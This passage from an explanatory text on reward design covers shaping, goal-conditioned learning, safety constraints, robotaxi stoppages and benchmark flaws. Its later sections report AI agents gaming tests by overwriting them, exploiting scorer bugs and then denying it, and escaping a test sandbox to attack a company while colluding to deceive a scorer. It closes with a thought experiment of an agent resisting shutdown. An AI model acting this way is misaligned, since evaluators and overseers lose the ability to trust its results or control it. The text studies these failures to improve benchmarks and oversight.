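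The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the formula normally adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts it on the next step. When an episode ends there is no next step, so a nonzero terminal potential would remain in the return.

This solution also removes some of the guidance, because if only the goal earns a reward, every episode that ends without reaching it has the same return, however close the agent came. Cipollone and colleagues therefore left the final potentials in place and trained two learners on the same experience. One used the shaped rewards to decide where to explore, and the other used the original rewards to learn the final policy.

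### The same best policy, but different learning

Shaping can preserve the best policy and still make an agent behave worse during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal. In one task, a wall with a single gap blocked the way. In the other, the barrier was a line of lava, and stepping in it ended the episode. The agents saw only the squares near them.

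They compared four rewards, with ten training runs per reward in each task. One had no shaping. Two used potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. Like the flawed bicycle reward, the fourth gave a bonus for getting closer in a straight line and no penalty for moving away. The table shows the results for agents that saw a seven-by-seven-square area.

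| Extra reward | Success with the wall | Success with the lava | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 97% | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 98% | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0% | 0% | 8% |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two squares could earn them about as much as reaching the goal. They also fell into the lava least often, probably because they spent their time going back and forth.

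The straight-line potential did not clearly improve on having no shaping, because it drew agents towards the lava instead of the gap. It also more than doubled the early deaths. The potentials were negative everywhere except in terminal states, where they were zero, so stepping into lava brought an immediate gain. Halfway to the goal, an agent earned about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy. However, the agents took time to learn this.

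The shortest-path potential helped most in the lava task, where agents without shaping usually failed because they could not find the gap. This improvement was only just statistically significant with the seven-by-seven view but clearer with a five-by-five view. But with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with this potential never learned the wall task, which every unshaped agent learned, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. The shortest-path potential also takes more work to build, because the designer needs a complete map to calculate it.

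### A goal supplied as an input

With the methods described so far, a designer who wants the parcel on desk 14 instead of desk 12 has to train another agent. A *goal-conditioned* policy takes the goal as an input along with the current state, so one agent can learn to reach many goals. The designer supplies a set of goals and a test for each, and the agent maximises its average return over all of them.

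*ACDC* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 0 if the result is within a set distance of the goal and −1 otherwise. The −1 is again a step cost, and an agent can still make thousands of attempts and receive only −1.

Hindsight experience replay, a method from Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets an agent learn from those failures. Suppose an agent has to turn 0000 into 1111 by flipping bits, but after four flips it has reached 0011. The program stores the attempt twice, once with the original target and once as if the target had been 0011.

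| Action | Result | Reward, target 1111 | Reward, target 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

The first copy contains no success, but from the second the agent can learn that flipping bit 4 turns 0010 into the target, 0011. Changing the target afterwards is valid because it affected only which bits the agent chose to flip, not what each flip did. After many such attempts, the agent can learn the general rule of flipping the bits that differ from the target and apply it to targets it has never reached.

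With this method, the algorithm that had failed above 13 bits solved the task with up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. The best version used several states from later in the same attempt as substitute targets, instead of only the final state.

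They then tried several rewards based on the box's distance from its target in place of the sparse reward. The arm failed every task with each of them, with or without relabelling. Some agents learned not to touch the box, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving it the wrong way. An agent that cannot yet control the box is penalised less if it leaves the box alone, so a reward meant to guide it towards the goal can teach it to do nothing.

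### The limits of relabelling

Relabelling works less well when the goal is far from anything the agent reaches by chance. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the probability of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start. For example, a robot that never leaves the charging bay can relabel its attempts only with places in the bay.

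The method also needs a way to work out which goal an attempt achieved. This is easy when the goal is a position. But many different states satisfy a goal such as "wash up the dishes", and one state can satisfy several goals, as Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. They built a test from the video game Craftax with 512 goals, including standing next to a tree and making a diamond pickaxe, each of which a program can check from what the agent observes.

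Their method learns about all 512 goals from every step, so it doesn't have to choose substitute goals. The network takes in the state and outputs an estimate for every action under every goal. This made training 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling every step separately for each goal was 264 times slower than the new method.

The network learned many hard goals that other methods missed but did worse on some easy ones, probably because it had to divide its capacity among all the goals. Matthews and colleagues then used it to teach a second network that received the current goal as an input, and the two together did best overall. The method needs a fixed list of goals, short enough for each goal to have its own output, so it would not suit goals that users write freely.

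### Very deep networks without a designed reward

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach commanded goals without rewards or demonstrations. Their algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two networks. The first receives a state and an action from one run and learns to pick out a later state from that run among states from other runs. It thereby learns which actions tend to lead to which states. The second network, the policy, learns to choose the actions that the first rates as most likely to lead to the goal.

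Formally, the agent still maximises a goal reward, which Wang and colleagues define as proportional to the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. Nobody has to write this reward or measure it during training, but the designer still chooses which features of a state, such as the agent's position, make up a goal.

Agents of this kind usually have networks of about four layers. Wang and colleagues used up to 64 layers in their main experiments and measured how many of 1,000 steps each agent spent near its goal. The deeper networks scored two to five times as high in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes and more than 50 times as high in tasks with a simulated human body. A fiftyfold gain means the four-layer agent spent at most 20 of the 1,000 steps near the goal, so the largest multiples partly reflect how badly the shallow networks did.

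Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the simulated human fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Scores in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, the most the researchers had the resources to test.

The deep networks also seem to have learned something like the shortest-path potential without a map. In one maze, the agent had to begin by moving away from the goal. A four-layer network rated states by their straight-line distance to the goal, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer network's ratings followed the route through the maze.

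The gains depended on how the agent gathered experience. A deep network that learned only from a shallow agent's attempts did about as badly as a shallow network, because those attempts covered too little of the world. Extra depth also helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of past data, and deeper networks needed more computing power. The method removes the need to design a reward, but the agent still has to explore widely.

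### Example images and a learned classifier

Some goals are easier to show than to describe. A neatly folded shirt would be hard to define by the positions of its threads, but a designer can photograph folded and unfolded shirts and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then tests whether the agent has reached the goal. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image shows success, the agent's reward can be D at each step, or 1 when D passes a threshold.

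The designer has to collect and label the images, and usually add more when the agent finds ways to fool the classifier. A reward based on a threshold is as sparse as any other goal reward. Using D itself as the reward may give the agent some guidance, but a classifier trained only on finished and unfinished shirts may score a half-folded shirt no higher than a crumpled one. The designer also has to choose the reward formula carefully, because some formulas have side effects. The logarithm of D, for example, can encourage an agent to end the episode early, as it did in imitation learning.

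Outside a simulation, a goal defined by position can also depend on a learned program. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their pick-and-place policy to a real robot, a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy had learned from exact positions and could not cope with small errors in the estimates, so it succeeded in only two of five trials. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five.

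Designers can also use a learned judgement of images to set a potential instead of the goal reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that handles both images and text. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change the best policy, even if the potentials are wrong or change during training. Mistakes in the model's judgement can still slow learning, whereas mistakes in a classifier that decides the goal reward can change the best policy.

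### A written instruction with tests or a rubric

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as an instruction, such as "fix the bug that makes the date appear twice". Matthews and colleagues note that written goals are also becoming common in robotics. The instruction alone provides no reward, so the designer also supplies a way to check the result.

For software, the designer usually specifies the goal state as a set of tests, and the agent maximises the chance of passing them all or the share that it passes. For work without a single right answer, such as a research summary, the designer can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a person or another model mark the result. The instruction is easy to write, but every new task needs its own tests or criteria. A rubric also adds the work of marking each attempt and the risk that the marker is wrong.

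Tests can provide as sparse a reward as any other goal, as they did for most of the bugs in Li and Shi's software-repair experiment. A rubric can give partial credit more easily. But if some criteria are much easier to meet than others, the agent may earn points for the easy ones and leave the main task undone.

A designer can also ask a language model to write the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used such rewards, including penalties for making no progress. These rewards did not have the potential-based form, so they were not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The paper also warns that a bonus repeated at every step can delay the end of the task, just as a bonus for staying upright could keep a robot driving in a loop.

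## Combining a goal with safety limits

A goal test for delivered parcels takes no account of collisions along the way. The robot's designer has to combine two measures, the return from deliveries and the expected harm from collisions, and can do so in three common ways:

- A *weighted sum* subtracts a fixed number of points for each unit of harm, and the agent maximises the total.
- A *constraint* sets a limit on expected harm, and the agent maximises its return among the policies that stay under it.
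- *Strict priority* for safety keeps only the policies with the least expected harm, and uses the return to choose among those.

The earlier example, which gave 10 points for a delivery and subtracted 100 for a collision, used a weighted sum. The table compares the weighted sum with the other two methods for a robot that can only go or stay and faces no risk if it stays. The constraint allows an average of one collision per hundred delivery requests.

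| Collision risk per trip | Weighted sum | Constraint of 1% | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Always goes | Always goes | Never goes |
| 5% | Always goes | Goes for one request in 5 | Never goes |
| 20% | Never goes | Goes for one request in 20 | Never goes |

If the robot accepts a share q of the requests it receives and each trip has a 5 per cent risk of a collision, it causes an average of 0.05q collisions per request received. To stay within a limit of 0.01, it can accept at most one-fifth of the requests. With a limit of zero, it can't accept any.

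The trips the robot still makes are as dangerous as before, because the limit applies to the average. If requests differ in risk, the robot does best to use its allowance on the safest ones. Suppose half of them carry a 1 per cent risk and half a 9 per cent risk. The robot can then accept all the safer requests and one in nine of the others, or about 56 per cent of all requests. A designer who wants the risk to be below 1 per cent on every trip has to specify that limit for each trip, and a robot that always faces a 5 per cent risk will then make no trips.

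### A penalty that adjusts itself

Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected harm, and d the limit. The constrained problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to train an agent on this problem is to turn it back into a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. The weight, λ, is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

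and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent causes too much harm and falls while it causes less than the limit allows.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points per delivery, has a 5 per cent risk on every trip, and starts with λ = 0. A trip earns 9.5 points on average and incurs an average penalty of 0.05λ, so it is worth making while λ is below 190. While the robot accepts every request, its harm exceeds the limit by 0.04. If η is 100, the multiplier rises by 4 per round and reaches 192 after 48 rounds. The robot then stops making deliveries. Its harm is now 0.01 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 1 per round until trips are worthwhile again. From then on, the robot alternates between one round of deliveries and about four rounds without any.

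The robot accepts an average of one request in five over these rounds, as the constraint allows. But the policy the designer saves at the end of training accepts either every request or none, depending on when training stopped. Most learning algorithms change a policy more gradually, but they can still overshoot, so the designer has to measure the final policy's harm separately.

A designer can state a limit in collisions, which are easier to think about than points, and let training find the weight instead of fixing it in advance. Designers of side-effect penalties usually had to find the weight by trial and error.

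The multiplier has its own weaknesses. If harm stays below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero, and the agent gains nothing by being more careful. For example, a robot with a limit of 1 per cent has no reason to slow down to cut its risk from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent. If the limit is zero, harm can never be below it, so the multiplier can never fall. When every delivery carries some risk, the penalty then keeps rising until the robot stops making deliveries.

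Strict priority has the same effect without any training. It works like the dictionary ordering in Murphy's game-playing program, which compared levels only if the worlds were equal. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision ranks below staying in the bay, however many parcels it would deliver. Strict priority is useful only if some productive policy is exactly as safe as the safest idle one. A designer can relax it by treating small differences in risk as ties, but this is equivalent to a constraint that limits harm to the least possible amount plus the tolerance.

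### The freezing robot

Robots that move among people have faced this difficulty in practice. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a crowd judges every way forward to be unsafe, so it either stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

This happens because uncertainty grows the further ahead the robot predicts. Suppose five people are walking towards a robot across a lobby, side by side and 2 metres apart, and the robot must keep out of any place where one of them might be. It can predict each person's position one second ahead to within half a metre, which leaves gaps a metre wide. Two seconds ahead, the error is a metre and the gaps have closed. The robot finds no safe path, although people walk through such crowds all the time. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth in uncertainty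 an "uncertainty explosion".

Predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough. If the five people were walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knew their intended paths exactly would still find no gap. Some of them would step aside as it approached, but a robot that predicts their paths as if it weren't there cannot account for this.

Trautman and Krause addressed this by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. Their model starts from a range of likely paths for each, then lowers the probability of any combination that brings two of them too close together. In the combinations that remain likely, the robot and the people all give way a little, and the robot follows its path from the best combination. Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs through real crowds. At densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, the version that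 also modelled people's destinations did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A comparable planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

So the cooperative model was safer and less prone to freezing. But it depends on people noticing the robot, and someone looking at a phone may not make room.

Later researchers tried to reduce that dependence. *Frozone* (2020) is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre and does not assume that people will cooperate. The robot tracks the people around it, predicts which of them are likely to make it freeze, and steers away from the area where that would happen before reaching it. According to the paper, above a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing altogether without people's help.

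*Dense Crowd Flow-Informed Path Planning* (Pruc, Zilberstein and Biswas, 2022) treats a crowd as a moving fluid, so that a robot can join a stream of people going its way. In simulation and in tests on real robots, the robot reached its goal sooner and disturbed people less than one using a standard planner. This should help more where people move in streams than where they mill about.

### Stuck behind a pillar

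A robot can also get stuck even when nothing around it moves and it knows exactly where everything is. A common safety method, the *control barrier function*, can cause this. The designer gives each state a number that shows which side of the safety boundary it is on, and proves that the controller will never let the robot cross that boundary. In many systems, the function acts as a filter that replaces an ordinary controller's command with the closest command that satisfies the safety condition.

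Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal that lies directly behind a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre. If x is its distance from the pillar's centre, a suitable barrier function is h = x² − 1, which is positive outside the pillar and zero at its surface. A typical filter lets h fall no faster than h itself, in units per second. At a forward speed v, h falls at a rate of 2xv, so the limit on speed is

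v ≤ (x² − 1)/(2x).

The controller keeps commanding 1 metre per second. The filter allows 0.75 at a distance of 2 metres, about 0.42 at 1.5 metres, about 0.10 at 1.1 metres, and zero at the pillar's surface. The closest permitted command is always in the same direction at a lower speed, so the robot slows down as it approaches the pillar and never goes round it. Engineers call this *deadlock*. The filter is still working correctly, because it only has to guarantee that the robot never hits the pillar.

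If the robot is stuck at a round pillar, a small push to one side frees it, because the direction to the goal then points slightly past the pillar. A long flat wall is worse because the robot slides along it to the point nearest the goal and stays there. If somebody pushes it aside, it slides back.

One solution is to add a planner that plans the whole route and proposes commands that lead round the wall, so that the filter corrects only last-moment errors. Another is to train the controller to keep moving. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle safety and the task separately. They first build a *shield*, a set of simple controllers they can check for safety, and then train a neural network to do the task. The shield checks the network's action one step ahead and takes over if the action might lead out of the region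 where the shield can keep the system safe. Because they check only the simple controllers, they could verify systems described by more than 800 numbers.

The network also earns a reward for activity, because the shield is not meant to do the task. It gets 1 point for each quantity that should keep changing, such as a robot's speed, whenever that quantity is above a threshold. Standing still at the wall then earns less than moving. But driving back and forth in front of the wall earns as much as driving round it, unless the reward also depends on progress towards the goal.

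### Demanding arrival and safety together

A *reach-avoid* specification defines success as eventually entering a goal region and never entering an unsafe one. It combines a liveness property with a safety property, so neither the parked delivery robot nor the one stuck behind the pillar satisfies it.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove that a system meets such a specification. Engineers use a barrier function to prove that the system stays safe, and a *Lyapunov function* to prove that it reaches its goal. The Lyapunov function's value falls as the system approaches the goal, like a store of energy running down.

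A single function V can show both that a system stays safe and that it reaches its goal. Suppose V is never negative, is at most 100 in every starting state and is above 100 in every unsafe state. Suppose also that V falls by at least 1 at every step until the system reaches its goal. The system can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise. It also can't go on forever without reaching the goal, because V would eventually fall below zero. It therefore reaches the goal safely within 100 steps. The minimum fall matters because, if V could fall by ever smaller amounts, the robot creeping towards the pillar might pass the test.

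Mandal and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another. Its goal was to reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the other craft. The safety rule was a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second at the target, rising by about 0.002 metres per second for each metre of distance. A craft that stayed far away and drifted slowly would have obeyed the limit without ever docking.

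They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and made several changes so that they could analyse it. They reduced its two inner layers from 256 units each to 20, and started the craft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. They also removed the craft's overall speed and the current speed limit from the network's inputs, because these could lead it to learn irregular paths that were harder to verify. They could then verify that the craft would reach its target using *k-induction*, a method that checks a number of consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. A separate method, based on functions like V, produced a controller that provably behaved safely. Several other methods failed to prove anything useful about the same task.

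This is strong evidence that designers can require a learned controller both to reach its destination and to stay safe, at least for a small network and a short approach. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the spacecraft's motion, so how well they carry over to the real spacecraft depends on how accurate that model is.

A guarantee of this kind is impossible if every route carries some risk. The designer can instead maximise the probability of arriving safely, but then every failure counts the same, as in the simulator-search design. Under this objective, a delivery robot should set off even with a 99 per cent risk of collision, because staying put has no chance of success. A designer who considers a collision worse than an undelivered parcel needs a separate limit on collisions.

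### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

The delivery-robot examples in which staying put carries no penalty all assume that the robot is parked somewhere harmless, but a driverless taxi is often somewhere that stopping can do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

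Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. A car that asks for confirmation waits until somebody answers, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026). At about 5 p.m. that day, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars stayed at their junctions. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

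Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.) The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the figures don't show how many were due to the confirmation rule.

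The harm is better documented. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Other cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work.

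A rule to wait for confirmation is sensible if the wait is short. Suppose crossing without confirmation has an expected loss of 10 points from possible crashes, and blocking the junction loses 1 point per minute. The car should wait if it expects an answer within 10 minutes. Otherwise it should cross or, better, pull over. If the rule ignores waiting time, the car will wait in both cases.

The wait also depends on how many other cars are sending requests. If remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 120, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, a new request has 1,200 others ahead of it and takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Testing a single car would not reveal this delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests poor management of such queues as one possible cause of the jams, and notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other.

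Smith, a legal scholar, also questions whether stopping in a lane should count as a safe fallback. Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a condition of minimal risk without human help. Smith has argued for years that this condition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in active traffic when a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

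Another mass stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions, and some passengers got out among moving traffic, though police reported no injuries. Stopping automatically was dangerous on an expressway, though it would have been safe in a car park.

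Autonomous cars can also get stranded for reasons other than excessive caution. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several more caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets. When more storms approached a few days later, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service in advance (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Suspending service is also a form of inaction, but it doesn't block traffic because the cars stay in a depot.

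### What companies and regulators changed

After the power cut, Waymo set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It also created a way to mark part of a city as having no power, so that cars there need to ask for confirmation less often. This makes the cars less cautious only where a power cut explains the dark lights, which is safer than making them less cautious everywhere. The same cars can also take too much risk. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's use of freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones.

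Regulators mostly responded by requiring companies to take action. California's DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of officials closing it off, and report data on immobilised vehicles. Texas began to require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publicly called on developers to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan failure.

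The Californian time limits work like the 60-second deadline for the lift, because a company that does nothing breaks them. The journalist Mariella Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will also fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. This fine would apply to a delay like the ambulance's 40 minutes, but not to one of 25 minutes.

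## How an agent can reach the goal state without succeeding

An agent can pass a goal test without achieving what the designer wanted, just as a robotaxi company can avoid California's new fine and still delay an ambulance. The agent may reach the goal state by a route nobody intended, or make the test wrongly report success. If the goal state already holds at the start, the agent can pass without acting. It may also reach the goal and then keep working, because nothing in the objective makes it stop.

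### Unwanted routes to the goal

A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. If both blocks are 3 centimetres high, that face is 3 centimetres above the table whether the red block sits on the blue one or lies upside down on the table, and flipping the block is easier than stacking it. The arm earned the reward only while it was not touching the block, which kept it from earning the reward by holding the block in the air but did not prevent the flip.

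*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar case, in which a simulated arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table. The arm moved the table instead, which brought the block to the right point in the room without sliding it across the tabletop. A designer could prevent this by measuring the block's position relative to the table or, in a simulation, by fixing the table to the floor.

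A better description of the goal would have been enough in both cases, because the final state differed from the one the designer wanted. But sometimes the final state is the same whether or not the agent succeeded. In many cybersecurity tests, for example, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. An agent that finds the flag in a published solution submits the same string as one that broke in. The evaluator therefore has to add a rule about how the agent gets the flag, such as "never search for the solution", and check what the agent did as well as what it submitted.

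### Fooling the goal test

An agent can also pass the test for success without achieving the goal. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes robots that learn from example images. In one case, an arm had to move an object to a target location, and an image classifier judged whether it had succeeded. The arm found an odd position to which the classifier gave a success probability of 1, although the object was not at the target. The classifier's training images included no failures that looked like this.

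High accuracy on ordinary images offers little protection, because training steers the agent towards whatever the classifier scores highly. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in 10,000. A designer who checks a few hundred images will probably see no mistakes. An agent that visits 100,000 failed states will find about ten that the classifier accepts, and its learning algorithm will reinforce the actions that led to them. To address this, Singh and colleagues had the robot show a person some of the states the classifier rated most likely to be successes, and retrained the classifier on the person's answers.

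Tests written as ordinary code have gaps too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents and found that in seven of them a passing result did not reliably indicate success. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. By replacing the tests with a check that 1 equals 1, it could score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs.

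The audit also found a gap in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites and which some of the auditors had worked on. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause, then infers the data from the delay. The test checked only for a SLEEP command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in its query, even where the database would never run it.

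The third gap was in how a benchmark graded the agent's own report. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data source. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's log of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. The researchers gave this scorer three submissions with equally tidy logs.

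| Submission | Original score | Score against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues wrote these submissions themselves, so the table only shows what the scorer would accept. But METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that found and exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same models disavowed cheating when asked, so they had not misunderstood the task.

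*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious case that followed in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

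### When the goal state already holds

An agent can end in the goal state by doing nothing if its task starts there. This happens in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents set in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to read or change a database of orders or bookings, under a written policy on what it may do.

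Each task comes with a list of the changes that a correct agent would make to the database. The scoring program applies these to the starting database to get a target, and compares the target with the database the agent leaves behind. Some tasks also list facts that the agent must tell the customer. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact. If a task lists no facts, r_output is 1 automatically.

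In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the policy allows only one of these requests. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must register the return of the bottle, change nothing else and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that does nothing fails because it neither registers the return nor mentions the figures.

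Other customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the target state is the same as the starting state. If the task also doesn't require any particular facts in the agent's replies, an agent that returns immediately without reading the request scores 1 × 1 = 1.

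Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran an idle agent on τ-bench. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, or 19 out of 50, and 6 per cent of the 115 shop tasks. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models when τ-bench appeared, had passed about 35 per cent of the airline tasks. The benchmark also measures reliability, the chance that an agent passes the same task in every one of several attempts. GPT-4o's result on the shop tasks fell from about 61 per cent for one attempt to about 25 per cent for eight. The idle agent's results did not fall, because it did the same thing every time.

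A positive goal can therefore reward inaction as much as a penalty-only objective does. The GOAL programming language avoids this by preventing an agent from adopting a goal it believes it has already achieved. That rule would not work for τ-bench, where some requests should leave the database unchanged. For those requests, the target database state omits the rest of the agent's job, which is to find out that the request is forbidden and tell the customer.

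In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested τ-bench's scorer, on the shop tasks only. They ran recorded runs, some of them altered, through the scoring program. A successful run scored 1. The same run with one wrong database entry scored 0, and so did a run that gave the customer a wrong answer. The scorer therefore detected wrong results well, but it still passed an empty run on 5 of the 115 tasks. The 2025 figure corresponds to about seven tasks. The papers do not explain the difference, but both numbers are small compared with the airline result.

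Both teams propose ways to catch the problem before a benchmark is released. In their checklist, Zhu, Jin and colleagues ask designers to choose target states that an agent can't reach by trivial changes, and to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only one of the ten benchmarks they audited included anything similar. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every scorer on forged submissions, including an empty one and one with invented data. The scorer passes if it gives the correct submission a strictly higher score than all the worse ones.

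These checks reveal the problem but do not fix tasks in which the agent should refuse. Removing those tasks would lower the idle agent's score to zero, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents grant forbidden refunds. A better fix would be to require the agent to give the customer an explanation and, as in AgentAbstain, to pair each of these tasks with one in which the agent should act.

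### The broom that keeps filling the cauldron

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a different failure in *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), using an example from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagined the broom as an agent that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

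This objective omits everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, a problem that side-effect penalties address. It also never gives the broom a reason to stop. The broom's expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and it can't be completely certain of that. Suppose it has filled the cauldron and is 99.9 per cent sure. Stopping gives an expected score of 0.999. If another bucket or a second look would make it 99.95 per cent sure, continuing gives 0.9995. However high the probability is, any action that raises it further beats stopping. The broom would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could no longer refill the cauldron after a leak.

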